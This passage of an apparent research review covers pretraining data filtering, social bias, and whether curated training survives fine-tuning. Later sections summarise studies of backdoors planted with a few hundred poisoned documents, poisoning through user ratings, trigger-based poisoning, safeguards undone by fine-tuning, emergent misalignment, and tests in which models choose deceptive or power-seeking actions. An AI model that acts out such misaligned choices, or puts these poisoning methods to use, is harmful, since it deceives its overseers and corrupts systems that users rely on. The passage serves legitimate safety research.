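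These figures are less reliable than they look. Deas and colleagues used the same dialect program as the 2021 study and asked three native speakers to check some of the texts it had selected from C4. The speakers found features of the dialect in fewer than half of them. Many of the rest were lists of search terms or rappers' names. The program's mistakes affect both the 42% figure and the comparison of the 16 filters, though they probably don't fully explain either.

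The three native speakers, all trained in linguistics, also judged what remained in C4 after the blocklist. They thought 24.5% of the texts with features of the dialect reinforced stereotypes, a smaller share than in the version without the blocklist. Some of these texts came from companies imitating the dialect in advertisements. Such judgments measure bias more directly than a count of swear words does, but the speakers' agreement on stereotypes was no better than chance, even though they agreed well on whether a text contained the dialect. A classifier trained on such labels would have no consistent standard to learn.

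Gender shows the same pattern. When Stranisci and Hardmeier applied C4's blocklist to text from 2024, it removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. Three toxicity classifiers each removed less than 1% of either. Much of the difference comes from pornography, since "pornographic actor" was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the filters removed. A developer may well want to remove that text, but doing so makes women appear less often in the training data than they did on the web.

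In a follow-up, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) extended the audit to transgender people. They collected 72,659 sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged. C4's blocklist had caught 76.8% of those that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned people described as cisgender, meaning not transgender. Because the sample contains only flagged sentences, these percentages are not the odds that a filter deletes an ordinary sentence about a transgender person. A different list, made up of slurs, flagged the transgender mentions slightly less often than the others.

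Stranisci and colleagues also had two linguistics students judge 500 sentences, and the students would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged. That probably overstates the filters' error rate, because the researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which automated systems disagreed. None of the four filters flagged a sentence that accused the Democratic Party of using asylum to bring in foreign voters. Both removing and keeping political text affect the model's political slant. The students sometimes recommended removing such text because it was slanted, but more often recommended keeping it because a model that never saw such views could not represent them.

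All of these audits measure what is in a corpus. To measure how much the missing text harms a model, researchers would have to train one model with it and one without it, then compare how well each serves the people concerned. Dodge and colleagues expect models trained without it to do worse on text from and about minorities. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* measured a drop in the same year that is consistent with this, but it came from methods for making an existing model less toxic, not from filtering a corpus. If the prediction is right, a stricter filter could reduce the abuse a model produces while widening the gap in accuracy between groups. The bias at release, *b*<sub>0</sub>, would then go down by one measure and up by another.

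### Removing a body of knowledge

The best results for filtering come from Anthropic's attempt to reduce what its models know about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which is a different problem from bias. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to recognise dangerous documents, removed those that scored above a cut-off, and trained a model from scratch on the rest. They trained a second model on the same number of unfiltered documents.

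On multiple-choice questions about such weapons, the unfiltered model scored 33.7% and the filtered one 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so filtering removed (33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25), or a third, of the knowledge the test could detect and left two thirds. At this cut-off, scores on harmless subjects did not drop significantly, even in chemistry and biology. The method took little enough compute to run on a whole training set.

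The classifier that scored highest on test documents was a large model with written instructions, but it took too much compute to run on everything. The researchers tried using it to recheck the documents that a smaller classifier had flagged. The model trained on the filtered data had slightly more knowledge of weapons than one trained without filtering. They suspect that the test documents, which a language model had written, differed too much from real web pages.

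Rathi and Radford got much larger effects by filtering individual tokens. If an article on hydroponic farming mentions salmonella, a document filter must delete or keep the whole article, while a token filter can remove just the few words about disease. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to remove it while preserving biology, in models of up to 1.8 billion weights.

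To label individual tokens, the researchers found features inside Google's Gemma 2 model that become active on medical text. They used these features to mark tokens in a sample of documents, then trained a small classifier on the result. During pre-training, the flagged tokens did not contribute to weight updates. The most effective version also replaced them with a placeholder, so the model being trained never saw them.

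The researchers' largest token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computation. With document filtering, the ratio was about one thirtieth. The token-filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams. Their performance fell slightly in biology and not noticeably in other subjects. Filtering became more effective as the models grew, which is encouraging for developers of far larger models.

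Filtering before training can remove a body of knowledge much more easily than a bias. Medical knowledge sits in passages with a recognisable vocabulary, and most text is about something else, so a developer can delete those passages and still have plenty to train on. The association between nurses and women has no vocabulary of its own, because it consists of the words "nurse" and "she", which a model needs, in sentences that are useful for other reasons.

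The goals differ too. A medical filter succeeds completely if the model learns no medicine, whereas a filter for gender bias about nurses aims for a particular proportion of pronouns, and removing more text of the same kind does not bring the model closer to it. If a filter deleted every sentence about nurses, the model would have to infer their gender from related subjects such as hospitals, caring and other jobs, which have similar associations.

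Rathi and Radford draw a related distinction between medicine and toxicity. A model trained without medical terms can detect that a medical question is unfamiliar, but this does not work for toxicity, because the words in an insult also appear in harmless sentences in the training data. In their experiments, token-filtered models identified medical text almost as well as unfiltered ones but did poorly at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. Filtering therefore leaves a model able to detect a subject missing from its training data, but not to make fine distinctions within that subject. Recognising a stereotype requires a fine distinction, because the same words can express a prejudice or report one.

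Even when filtering removes knowledge effectively, a model can regain it through retrieval. Rathi and Radford warn that a capable model might learn what it lacks from a few examples it finds with a search tool. They cite an experiment by O'Brien and colleagues in which filtering documents did not protect a model against this.

### Keeping bad text and teaching the model about it

Removing prejudiced text from training data may be a mistake if a model has to recognise prejudice in order to avoid it. Wu (2021) made this case early in *Filtering vs finetuning*, an opinion post that reports no experiment, using racism as the example. A user can ask even a filtered model for a racist essay, and a model that generalises well may be able to write one from what it knows about essays and arguments. Wu therefore preferred to leave the racist text in and fine-tune the model to argue against it, much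 as parents might teach a child about racism instead of sheltering the child from it. He expected filtering to work less well as models improved.

Longpre and colleagues trained 28 models with 1.5 billion weights each on differently curated data. Filtering out more toxic text made the models produce less of it, but also made them worse at identifying toxicity, even after further training on that task. The strictest filter also lowered scores on general question answering by 2.7% on average, though this may be partly because the model had less data to learn from. The models best at recognising toxicity were trained on data from which the researchers had removed the least toxic documents. A company that needs one model to write politely and another to moderate a forum may therefore want a different training set for each.

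In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) deliberately added toxic text to the training data. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, a small open model, on a fixed amount of C4 plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, the message board whose users had baited Tay. They then tried several methods for reducing toxicity after training. They added a polite instruction to the input, and they fine-tuned the models either on examples of good answers or on pairs of better and worse answers. They also used steering, in which researchers find the pattern of internal activity that distinguishes toxic from harmless text and push the model away from that pattern as it writes.

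The scores below are for prompts about 13 demographic groups and run from 0 to 100, with higher scores meaning more toxic output.

| Method applied after pre-training | C4 only | C4 plus 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Polite instruction | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |
| Fine-tuning on good answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Fine-tuning on pairs of answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |

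Without any of these methods, the model trained on 4chan text was more toxic than the clean model, but any one of them made it the less toxic of the two, although the gain from fine-tuning on good answers was small. Strong steering damaged the 4chan model's ability to predict ordinary text more than the clean model's, so a fairer comparison is between medium steering of the 4chan model and strong steering of the clean one, which did about equal damage. The 4chan model was still less toxic, scoring 8.2 against 19.8. Its advantage stopped growing when 4chan text made up around 10% of the training data, and above that the steered model became more toxic again.

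Li and colleagues explain the result by how a model stores concepts. A model has more concepts to represent than it has internal dimensions, so some concepts must overlap. They represent each concept *i* as a direction *v*<sub>i</sub> of length one and define its entanglement as the largest value of |*v*<sub>i</sub> · *v*<sub>j</sub>| over all other concepts *j*. A value of 0 means the concept does not overlap with any other, and a value of 1 means it coincides with another. In a tiny artificial model, a rare concept became less entangled as the researchers added examples of it to the data. If the same is true of toxicity, steering a model trained on plenty of it will disturb fewer unrelated concepts. Measurements on Olmo-1B fit this explanation, as simple classifiers applied to the model's internal activity identified toxic text slightly more accurately when training had included 4chan.

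This seems to conflict with a result from Rathi and Radford. When they taught their models to refuse medical questions, the model that had never seen medical tokens refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered model, and still answered ordinary requests. But a model only has to recognize a subject to refuse it, and unfamiliarity with the subject helps. To avoid toxicity, it has to distinguish between uses of the same words, which is harder if it hasn't seen those uses. Avoiding bias is much more like avoiding toxicity than like refusing a whole subject.

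A compromise is to keep toxic text but label it. In one method that Li and colleagues tested for comparison, each training text begins with a sentence stating whether it is toxic. When people later use the model, the system adds the "non-toxic" label to the input so that the model continues in that style. This lowered the score on the prompts about demographic groups from 41.4 to 19.0, but on a second set of prompts, chosen because they tend to provoke toxic replies, the score fell only from 31.2 to 30.1. Chen, Tucker and colleagues object that labelling still teaches a model the harmful content, which a determined user may be able to extract. This objection is strong for weapons manuals but weaker for prejudice, which users can supply themselves.

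Rewriting changes the text itself, as Musk proposed for Grok. It can correct a proportion that no filter would detect, such as the share of female pronouns in sentences about nurses, without removing the sentences. But the person or model doing the rewriting must identify which proportions are wrong, and by what standard, so any bias that goes undetected remains. A biased rewriter may also add its own biases to millions of documents.

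None of these experiments measures social bias directly. The Anthropic and token-filtering experiments measure knowledge, and the 4chan experiment measures toxicity with the Perspective API, which many developers also use as a filter. The 4chan experiment's prompts mention demographic groups, but Li and colleagues do not report whether the model treats those groups differently. A model that described every nurse as a woman could get a perfect score on all of these tests. Li and colleagues also leave open whether their result extends beyond toxicity.

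Their method is also risky for a system that keeps learning. The 4chan model is the less toxic of the two only while the steering or fine-tuning remains effective. If later training weakens that protection, its toxicity score moves back towards 49.5, compared with 41.4 for the model trained on C4 alone.

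## Whether a clean start survives later training

The cases of Tay and Grok could not establish premise 2, that later learning can change what a model learned from curated data. Experiments can test this premise because researchers control what a model learns first and what it learns afterwards. A useful starting point is a model small enough to work out by hand.

### A model with a single weight

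Let the model's only weight, *w*, be the probability it gives to "she" in a sentence about a nurse. Its developer has chosen equal representation as the standard and has curated the text so that *w* starts at 0.5. After release, the model trains on conversations in which 90% of the nurses are women. Write *w*<sub>new</sub> for the value that fits this new data best, here 0.9, and let the training loss be

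*L*(*w*) = ½*h*(*w* − *w*<sub>new</sub>)².

The curvature *h* is how sharply the loss rises as *w* moves away from its best value. It is large if the new data contains a lot about nurses and zero if it contains nothing about them. Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes the weight at each step by the slope of the loss times a step size *s*, in the downhill direction. The slope is *h*(*w* − *w*<sub>new</sub>), so every step multiplies the remaining gap by 1 − *sh*. After *t* steps,

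*w*<sub>t</sub> = *w*<sub>new</sub> + (1 − *sh*)<sup>t</sup>(*w*<sub>0</sub> − *w*<sub>new</sub>).

If *sh* = 0.01, 37% of the starting gap remains after 100 steps and 5% after 300, so the probability of "she" rises from 0.5 to 0.75 and then to 0.88. If the developer's limit is 0.6, the model crosses it at step 29. With less careful curation that left *w* at 0.55, the model would have crossed it at step 16. The better curation therefore delays the crossing by 13 steps but does not change where the model ends up.

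But if *h* = 0, the later data has no effect on the weight, which keeps its curated value however long training continues. This is the only case in which a clean start lasts in this model.

Large models differ from this one in ways that could make a clean start more or less likely to last. They have billions of weights, each serving many purposes, so training on cookery questions might change how a model writes about nurses. But a large model can usually fit the same new data in many ways, and its starting point affects which one it reaches, so pre-training may have a permanent effect. A large model also processes new text using what it learned earlier, and developers often stop training long before it has fully fitted the new data.

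### The dispute over bias transfer

The bias transfer hypothesis is that social biases a model acquires in pre-training reappear in its behaviour after fine-tuning. If so, cleaning the pre-training data should reduce bias in the fine-tuned model. Finding that this bias depends on later training data instead would support premise 2.

Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020) ran an early test in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a small language model that developers mostly used for classifying text, to detect hate speech. Such classifiers tend to wrongly flag harmless sentences that mention groups, such as "I am a Muslim", so the researchers penalised the model during this first round for relying on group names. They then fine-tuned it on new examples from the same source without the penalty and checked whether the benefit remained.

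Much of the reduction in bias from the first-round penalty survived the second round of training. The bias score is the sum of the gaps between each group's false-alarm rate and the overall rate. It was 21.5 for a model trained only in the second round, 17.7 for one trained in both rounds without the penalty, and 10.0 for one trained with the penalty in the first round. Applying the penalty in the final round worked better, with a score of 4.8.

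The benefit shrank when the second round used data from a different website. In one such test, the penalty in the first round lowered the score only from 14.0 to 12.2, less than the variation between runs. In a test of gender stereotypes, the model trained in two rounds with early mitigation was more biased than a model that had skipped the first round.

Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, also used RoBERTa but reached a much less hopeful conclusion. They trained it to predict people's occupations from more than 400,000 online biographies, with the pronouns removed, and to detect toxic comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages. Before this training, they either removed gender associations from the model's internal representation of words, added random noise to that representation, or replaced all the pre-trained weights with random ones.

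Removing gender associations beforehand had almost no effect on the bias of the finished occupation classifier. However strongly the researchers removed them, the classifier was 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon from a man's biography as from a woman's. Even models that had never been pre-trained had nearly the same pattern of bias across occupations (a correlation of 0.93), so the biographies alone were enough to produce it.

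In a regression, the later training data also mattered more than the pre-trained model's bias. A 10% increase in the share of an occupation's biographies that used "she" was associated with a 6.5% increase in the ratio of women's to men's rates of correct classification. A reduction in the pre-trained model's bias about as large as the debiasing method achieved for nurses was associated with a change of only 0.5%. For toxic comments, the pre-trained model's bias mattered more than it did for occupations, but the later data still mattered most.

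One result from Steed and colleagues points in the opposite direction from their others and fits the one-weight model surprisingly well. They deleted every comment that mentioned certain groups from the Wikipedia data used for fine-tuning. The pre-trained model kept its old pattern of false alarms almost intact, with a correlation of 0.93, and it labelled the single word "gay" toxic. A model without pre-training lost the pattern. Without new evidence about a group, the pre-trained model kept what it had learned from the web. A well-curated model should keep its good start in the same way, though Steed and colleagues did not have one to test.

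Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024), in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, repeated much of this with BERT and got mostly the same results. Balancing the numbers of men and women in the biographies had no effect, as in the earlier study. But when they also deleted the 75 words most closely associated with "he" and "she", the pre-trained model's bias fell for every occupation.

The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Jin and colleagues changed how a model performed one task and then trained it on the same task or a similar one, so much could carry over. Steed and colleagues changed associations between words and then trained the model on a task for which it had plenty of new evidence. They consider Jin and colleagues' result compatible with their own. Neither team changed the pre-training text, so both papers provide only indirect evidence about curation.

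### Bias transfer in newer models

RoBERTa has at most a few hundred million weights, and it fills in missing words rather than generating text. *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) tested several larger models that generate text, using sentences in which a pronoun could refer to either of two occupations. For each of 40 occupations, the study measured how much more often a model chose that occupation when the pronoun was male than when it was female, then averaged the size of these differences.

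Fine-tuning the models to follow instructions reduced this average from 40.9% to 34.1% for Mistral 7B and from 30.9% to 29.5% for Falcon 40B. Across occupations, bias before fine-tuning correlated with bias afterward at 0.99 for Mistral and 0.98 for Falcon. Sivakumar and colleagues conclude that developers should make pre-trained models fairer, because the bias will otherwise persist.

A high correlation shows that the occupations a model most associates with men are the same before and afterwards, but the bias could halve for every occupation without lowering the correlation. Something similar happened with Llama 3 70B, whose average bias fell from 22.0% to 9.9% when the researchers put the question as a multiple-choice prompt, while the correlation stayed at 0.94. Both stages of training may also draw on the same culture, so later data could produce the pattern even in a model that started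 without it. The researchers make no claim about causes.

Their results with prompts suggest that curating pre-training data may not be enough for some models, because a few sentences from memory or retrieval could outweigh an association from pre-training, in either direction. Llama 3 8B had an average bias of about 28%. A hundred stereotypical examples in the prompt raised it to 31%, and a hundred examples that contradicted the stereotypes lowered it to 21%. A prompt stating that most people in typically female jobs were men, and vice versa, lowered it to 9% and partly reversed the pattern. A similar statement had little effect on Falcon.

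Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, came closer to establishing what causes a model's biases by swapping fine-tuning datasets between models. They fine-tuned two pre-trained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on their own instruction datasets and on each other's, three times per combination. They tested each resulting model for 32 cognitive biases, such as letting an irrelevant number influence an estimate. The models' biases mostly resembled those of models with the same pre-training rather than those of models fine-tuned on the same instructions, which suggests that pre-training influenced the biases more than the later data did.

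The grouping was real but weak. On a scale where 1 means perfectly separate groups and 0 means overlapping ones, grouping by pre-trained model scored 0.104 and grouping by instructions scored 0.028. The two models differ in size and design as well as training text, so the experiment does not show that the text alone caused the grouping. Only a few of the 32 biases are social, such as stereotyping.

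Their results on belief bias, the habit of judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, are the most useful for anyone who tests a model before release. On one measure, which runs from −1 to 1, the pre-trained OLMo scored 0.04 and T5 scored −0.03, so both looked nearly unbiased. After their original fine-tuning, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. Most of the models with swapped instructions kept the direction typical of their pre-trained base. A model can apparently have a latent bias that shows only after later training, in which case a test at release would understate the problem.

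### Changing the pre-training text itself

The cleanest way to test premise 2 is to train several models from scratch on different text, give them all the same later training and compare them. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this in *Alignment Pretraining* with four models of 6.9 billion weights, to find out whether a model trained on text about treacherous AI systems becomes more likely to act like one. Their test describes a situation, such as designing a successor, and offers the model two actions. One is what the model's developers would want, and the other is misaligned, meaning that it serves the model's own ends through means such as deception or seeking power.

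The model trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Filtering out most text about AI lowered this to 31%. Adding invented documents in which AI systems behave well, about 1% of the total, lowered it to 9%. All the models then received the same further training on 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 comparisons between answers. With an added instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary web text still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, while the model trained with the added documents chose it 9% of the time.

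So pre-training data can affect behaviour even after a large amount of later training. But the later training had little to do with the behaviour being tested. Tice and colleagues point out that its safety examples dealt with toxic language and dangerous requests, whereas the test is about deception and power. In the one-weight model, this corresponds to a small *h*. Their models also learned from a fixed set of conversations, not from a stream of users who pushed them in the opposite direction.

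The same experiments show that late data can have a large influence. One model was trained on text about well-behaved AI systems only in an extra billion tokens at the end of pre-training, half of them from invented documents. After the later training, it made misaligned choices 15.2% of the time, close to the 13.2% for a model trained on ten times as much of this text throughout pre-training. A million conversations with an assistant would total about as many tokens as the invented documents, half a billion, if each ran to 500 tokens. Documents about badly behaved AI systems had a lasting harmful effect when they came late, but when they were spread throughout training, the finished model was less misaligned than the ordinary one.

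Tice and colleagues trained only one model of each kind and asked only questions with two possible answers. They did not measure social bias, though some of their questions covered sycophancy.

### Filtering that lasted

The best evidence that the effects of filtering can survive later training comes from *Deep Ignorance*, by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025). They wanted to release a model's weights publicly without giving away knowledge useful for biological weapons. Anyone with the weights can train the model further, so a safeguard that fine-tuning removes offers little protection.

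Their filter had two stages. They used a language model to extract telltale terms from 24,453 scientific papers on worrying areas of biology, then searched the training data for documents containing at least two of these terms. More than 90% of documents had fewer and passed without further checks. A small classifier could then process the rest and identify the harmless ones so they could be kept, including a lot of ordinary biology. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

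The researchers trained one model of 6.9 billion weights on unfiltered data and others on filtered data, each on 550 billion tokens. The strictest filter skipped the classifier and removed every document the search had found, 8.4% of the main training set. The researchers tested the models with a public test of knowledge related to biological threats. They found that always picking the longest answer would get 46% of its four-way questions right, so they discarded the questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. The models trained on filtered data scored close to chance on the remaining questions and showed no noticeable loss of other knowledge.

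The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of papers the filter had targeted. Every model's score rose, but the filtered models still scored lower than the unfiltered model had before fine-tuning. Safeguards that developers add after pre-training usually fail within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. One of these, circuit breaking, trains a model to scramble its internal activity when it processes dangerous text. It withstood much less fine-tuning than filtering did.

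The researchers also fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biological threats. Such harmless data is closer to what most deployed systems learn from. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, but the filtered models' scores did not change. A model cannot recover facts from text that does not contain them, so this is the *h* = 0 case again.

The protection failed when the researchers supplied the missing information in the prompt. They wrote 1,000 questions that each depended on the summary of one scientific paper. The filtered models did little better than guessing without the summaries, but nearly as well as the unfiltered model when given them. Circuit breaking prevented models from using the summaries, and combining it with filtering was safer than using either alone, but none of the combinations withstood fine-tuning and summaries together.

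In a blog post about *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI, the research group that trained the models, claims only that filtering makes them resistant to tampering. It does not expect filtering to withstand training on unlimited good data, but hopes that people with bad intentions will not have much of it. Assembling the papers and test questions cost more than $200,000.

### Why a prejudice may come back more easily

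Users readily supply prejudiced material to a system that learns from the public, so scarcity, the obstacle that EleutherAI relies on, does not protect such a system.

A model also has less to relearn with a bias than with a subject like virology. Virology consists of thousands of separate facts, and learning one does not teach the model the next. The association between nurses and women is a single proportion, and ordinary conversations can shift it even if they contain nothing a filter would have removed.

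O'Brien and colleagues make a similar distinction between knowledge and what they call propensities, such as writing toxic text or going along with harmful requests. They suspect filtering works for knowledge because the knowledge is precise and comes from a small part of the training data. A propensity needs no precise knowledge, and filtering out examples of it can backfire, as it did in Li and colleagues' 4chan experiment. To check, O'Brien and colleagues examined models that another team had trained on text with harmful content in general filtered out. These models did not consistently resist fine-tuning any better than unfiltered ones.

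Tice and colleagues found, however, that an inclination to behave well did survive later training. It came mainly from documents they added, and filtering alone achieved much less. If social bias follows the same pattern, developers would do better to add text that shows fair treatment than to delete text that shows unfair treatment. Neither group tried this for social bias.

### Harmless data that weakens safeguards

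In the one-weight model, data unrelated to nurses cannot change how the model treats them, but in large models unrelated data can have side effects. In 2023 Qi and colleagues reported that fine-tuning on harmless data could unintentionally weaken a model's safeguards, and several teams have since found the same. For example, circuit breaking collapsed after training on Wikipedia articles, and attacks on Bach and colleagues' Qwen model succeeded more often.

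A possible reason is that training after pre-training changes models only superficially. O'Brien and colleagues quote a 2023 study by Jain and colleagues, who describe fine-tuning as adding a thin "wrapper" around abilities that remain underneath. Further training can disrupt the wrapper without changing those abilities. This would explain why filtering outlasted circuit breaking, since a filtered model lacks the underlying abilities that further training could expose.

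The wrapper idea strengthens the earlier suggestion that curation would give a model a less biased state to revert to. This is still a guess, because these experiments measured refusals and dangerous knowledge rather than bias, but it is consistent with the small effect of instruction tuning on gender bias in Mistral and Falcon.

Betley and colleagues (2025) found that a well-behaved model can become misaligned across many subjects after fine-tuning on one kind of unsafe data, such as code with hidden security holes. They called this emergent misalignment. This is a serious problem for any plan to monitor only the subjects one cares about, because a company that checks new data for prejudice would have no reason to check code.

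In the one test that Tice and colleagues ran, the documents they added to pre-training did not protect a model from emergent misalignment, even though the documents' benefits had survived harmless training. They describe this as a side question that a more thorough attempt might answer differently. For now, the result supports premise 2, since a small amount of harmful data can still undo a good start that survives training on ordinary data. Neither experiment tested whether narrow training can produce broad social bias in the same way.

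### Why the training loss gives no warning

A developer who updates a model watches its training loss, which should fall. In the one-weight model, the loss is proportional to the square of the gap between *w* and *w*<sub>new</sub>. After 100 steps, it has dropped to 13% of its starting value, while the probability of "she" has risen from 0.5 to 0.75. The loss measures how well the model fits the new data, so it does not measure whether the model meets the developer's standard.

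Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Stable but Wrong*, demonstrated this using school mathematics problems and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with 7 billion weights. They first fine-tuned the model on correct solutions, then on a mixture in which 60% of the examples were correct. The other 40% were problems about percentages, ratios and fractions, each with a final answer 1.25 times the true one.

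| Steps on the biased mixture | Training loss | Correct on affected problems | Correct on other problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.237 | 67.1% | 77.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.055 | 11.3% | 74.5% |
| 3,000 | 0.011 | 6.5% | 68.4% |
| 8,000 | 0.007 | 6.4% | 69.6% |

The loss indicated a successful training run. A test on the other problems would have shown a modest decline, and only a test on the affected problems revealed how badly the model performed on them. The errors were systematic enough to count as bias, although they did not disadvantage any group.

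The example is cruder than anything sincere users would produce. The altered solutions contained an explicit extra step multiplying the answer by 1.25, so anyone who read a few outputs would have noticed the error. A slight preference for one type of job applicant would be much harder to see, and the training loss would fall just as smoothly.

Zhang and colleagues also tested ways to correct such an error, in a simulated search for the best conditions for an experiment. They selected 19 runs in which the program had settled on the wrong one of two regions. Adding ten more correct measurements from random places fixed none of the runs, while adding five from near the neglected region fixed all 19. More good data is evidently not enough to remove a bias unless it bears on that bias, which again matches the one-weight model. The researchers knew in advance what the error was and where to find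 evidence against it, whereas a company whose assistant has picked up a bias from its users would first have to find the bias.

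## Poisoning: data planted to change what a system learns

In the mathematics experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the researchers planted the wrong answers themselves, but outsiders can do the same to a deployed system. Poisoning means planting data in what a system learns from or reads, in order to change its behaviour. Talking a chatbot into one offensive reply is not poisoning unless it also changes how the system later answers other people, or the same person in a later conversation. Dictating abuse to Tay was not poisoning because it affected only the immediate reply.

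An attacker can plant data in four places.

| Entry point | What the attacker plants | Whose answers change | Could pre-training curation stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training text | Documents that a developer later trains on | Everyone's | Sometimes, if they are in the pre-training data and a filter recognises them |
| User ratings | Approval of bad answers | Everyone's, after the next update | No |
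| Stored memory | A note the assistant will read again | Usually one user's | No |
| Retrieved pages | A web page the system finds while answering | Those of anyone whose question leads to the page | No |

### The 250-document experiment

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known experiment on training text. Researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion weights. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each model's training text. Every poisoned document began normally, then contained a trigger phrase followed by nonsense. The researchers wanted each model to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. Hidden behaviour of this kind is called a backdoor.

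A hundred poisoned documents were too few to plant the behaviour, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The planted behaviour was gibberish rather than bias. The researchers chose it because they could measure it during pre-training, without further training.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them totaled 420,000 tokens. That was 0.0035% of the smallest model's standard training set of 12 billion tokens, and 0.00016% of the largest model's 260 billion. If the attack's success depended on the percentage of poisoned data, an attacker who needed 250 documents for the smaller set would need about 5,400 for the larger one. Earlier researchers had assumed that attackers controlled 0.1% of the training data, or about 155,000 documents of this length in the larger set. One person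 can write 250 documents, and a larger training set offers more places to plant them.

The one-weight model may explain why clean text offers so little protection. Ordinary text almost never contains the trigger, so it provides no evidence about what the model should do after the trigger (*h* = 0), and adding more of it does not correct the planted behavior. By contrast, ordinary text contains plenty of evidence about the association between nurses and women. Suppose a corpus has a million sentences that use a pronoun for a nurse, and 90% of them use "she". If an attacker adds 250 documents, each with 50 more sentences that call a nurse "she", the share rises only to 90.1%. If this reasoning is right, a few hundred poisoned documents are most dangerous on subjects that the rest of the data barely mentions, such as a new company or a minor politician.

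Souly and colleagues did not try to plant an opinion in their 250-document study, but they cite a 2023 experiment by Wan and colleagues that came closer to doing so. That experiment used about 100 poisoned examples in fine-tuning to make a model treat chosen words and phrases as negative.

Backdoors can also fade. In a second experiment, Souly and colleagues trained a model with 6.9 billion weights to switch from English to German after a trigger. The backdoor slowly weakened when they continued training on clean text alone. They did not test whether either backdoor would survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant, and they describe earlier findings on this as inconclusive.

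Training text is the only entry point where curation can block an attacker. Even an imperfect filter helps. If it removes 99% of the planted documents, the attacker has to plant 25,000 to get 250 through. Long runs of random words should be easy to catch, though Souly and colleagues did not test any filters. But toxicity and quality filters are not designed to catch a fluent, polite article that disparages a minor politician. Trusted sources are not necessarily safe either. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the text of Wikipedia, which curators usually treat as high quality.

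### Ratings from a single user

Many companies train their models on users' ratings. A malicious user can't write the model's answers, and millions of other people are also rating them. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested on Zephyr-7B, a small open model, whether one such user could still teach it false information. Their simulated attacker wrote prompts that led the model to give a false answer some of the time, then approved the false answers and disapproved of the true ones. The researchers mixed these ratings with ordinary ones and trained the model on all of them.

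One falsehood concerned an invented animal called a "wag". Before the attack, the model chose the false description in 5% of multiple-choice tests. After training on 2,000 ratings, a tenth of them poisoned, it did so in 65%. For fake financial news, the rate rose from 34% to about 81%. Again, the number of poisoned ratings mattered more than their share. A hundred were enough for a measurable effect, and the success rate was still 73% when 10,000 ordinary ratings diluted them. Scores on a general knowledge test barely changed, so that test alone would not have revealed the attack.

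The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. With up to 5,000 ratings, as many as 40% of them poisoned, the model went back to its original answers about wags and financial news. With 10,000 ratings, half of them poisoned, it gave false answers 16% of the time. The figures were also much lower with a second training method, at 11% in multiple choice and 5% in open answers. Hillel and colleagues trained only open models on the poisoned ratings, so they could not test the safeguards that commercial systems may have.

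They had more success with insecure code. After 200 poisoned ratings out of 2,000, the model used a known unsafe setting in 60% of its open-ended solutions. The researchers suspect that ratings can more easily strengthen something a model already does than teach it a new fact. They did not measure bias, but most models can already produce stereotypes and one-sided recommendations, so poisoned ratings may strengthen these more easily than they teach new facts about the wag.

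Pre-training curation cannot prevent this attack because the ratings don't exist until after release. The attacker can also put the false statement in the prompt, so a model can be led to repeat it even if it never appeared in the pre-training data.

### When clean data strengthens the poison

In these experiments, clean data at worst failed to dilute the poison, but *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports cases in which it made the poison work. The researchers told Qwen3-8B, an open model, to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The 5,000 resulting lists contained no German words. A fresh copy of the model fine-tuned on these lists alone never answered in German. The researchers then mixed the same lists with 100,000 that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. A fresh copy fine-tuned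 on this mixture answered in German in 72% of tests that mentioned Michael and in none that did not.

In the poisoned lists, the name Michael and the task of continuing numbers always occur together, so training can attribute the German to either. It tends to settle on the task, and the effect then doesn't show up in ordinary conversation. The clean lists present the same task without German, which leaves the name as the only explanation. The researchers put this into a simple formula for *L*, the fraction of the planted trait that the model shows when it meets the trigger:

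*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*<sub>p</sub> + *c*/(*a* + *qn*<sub>c</sub>)).

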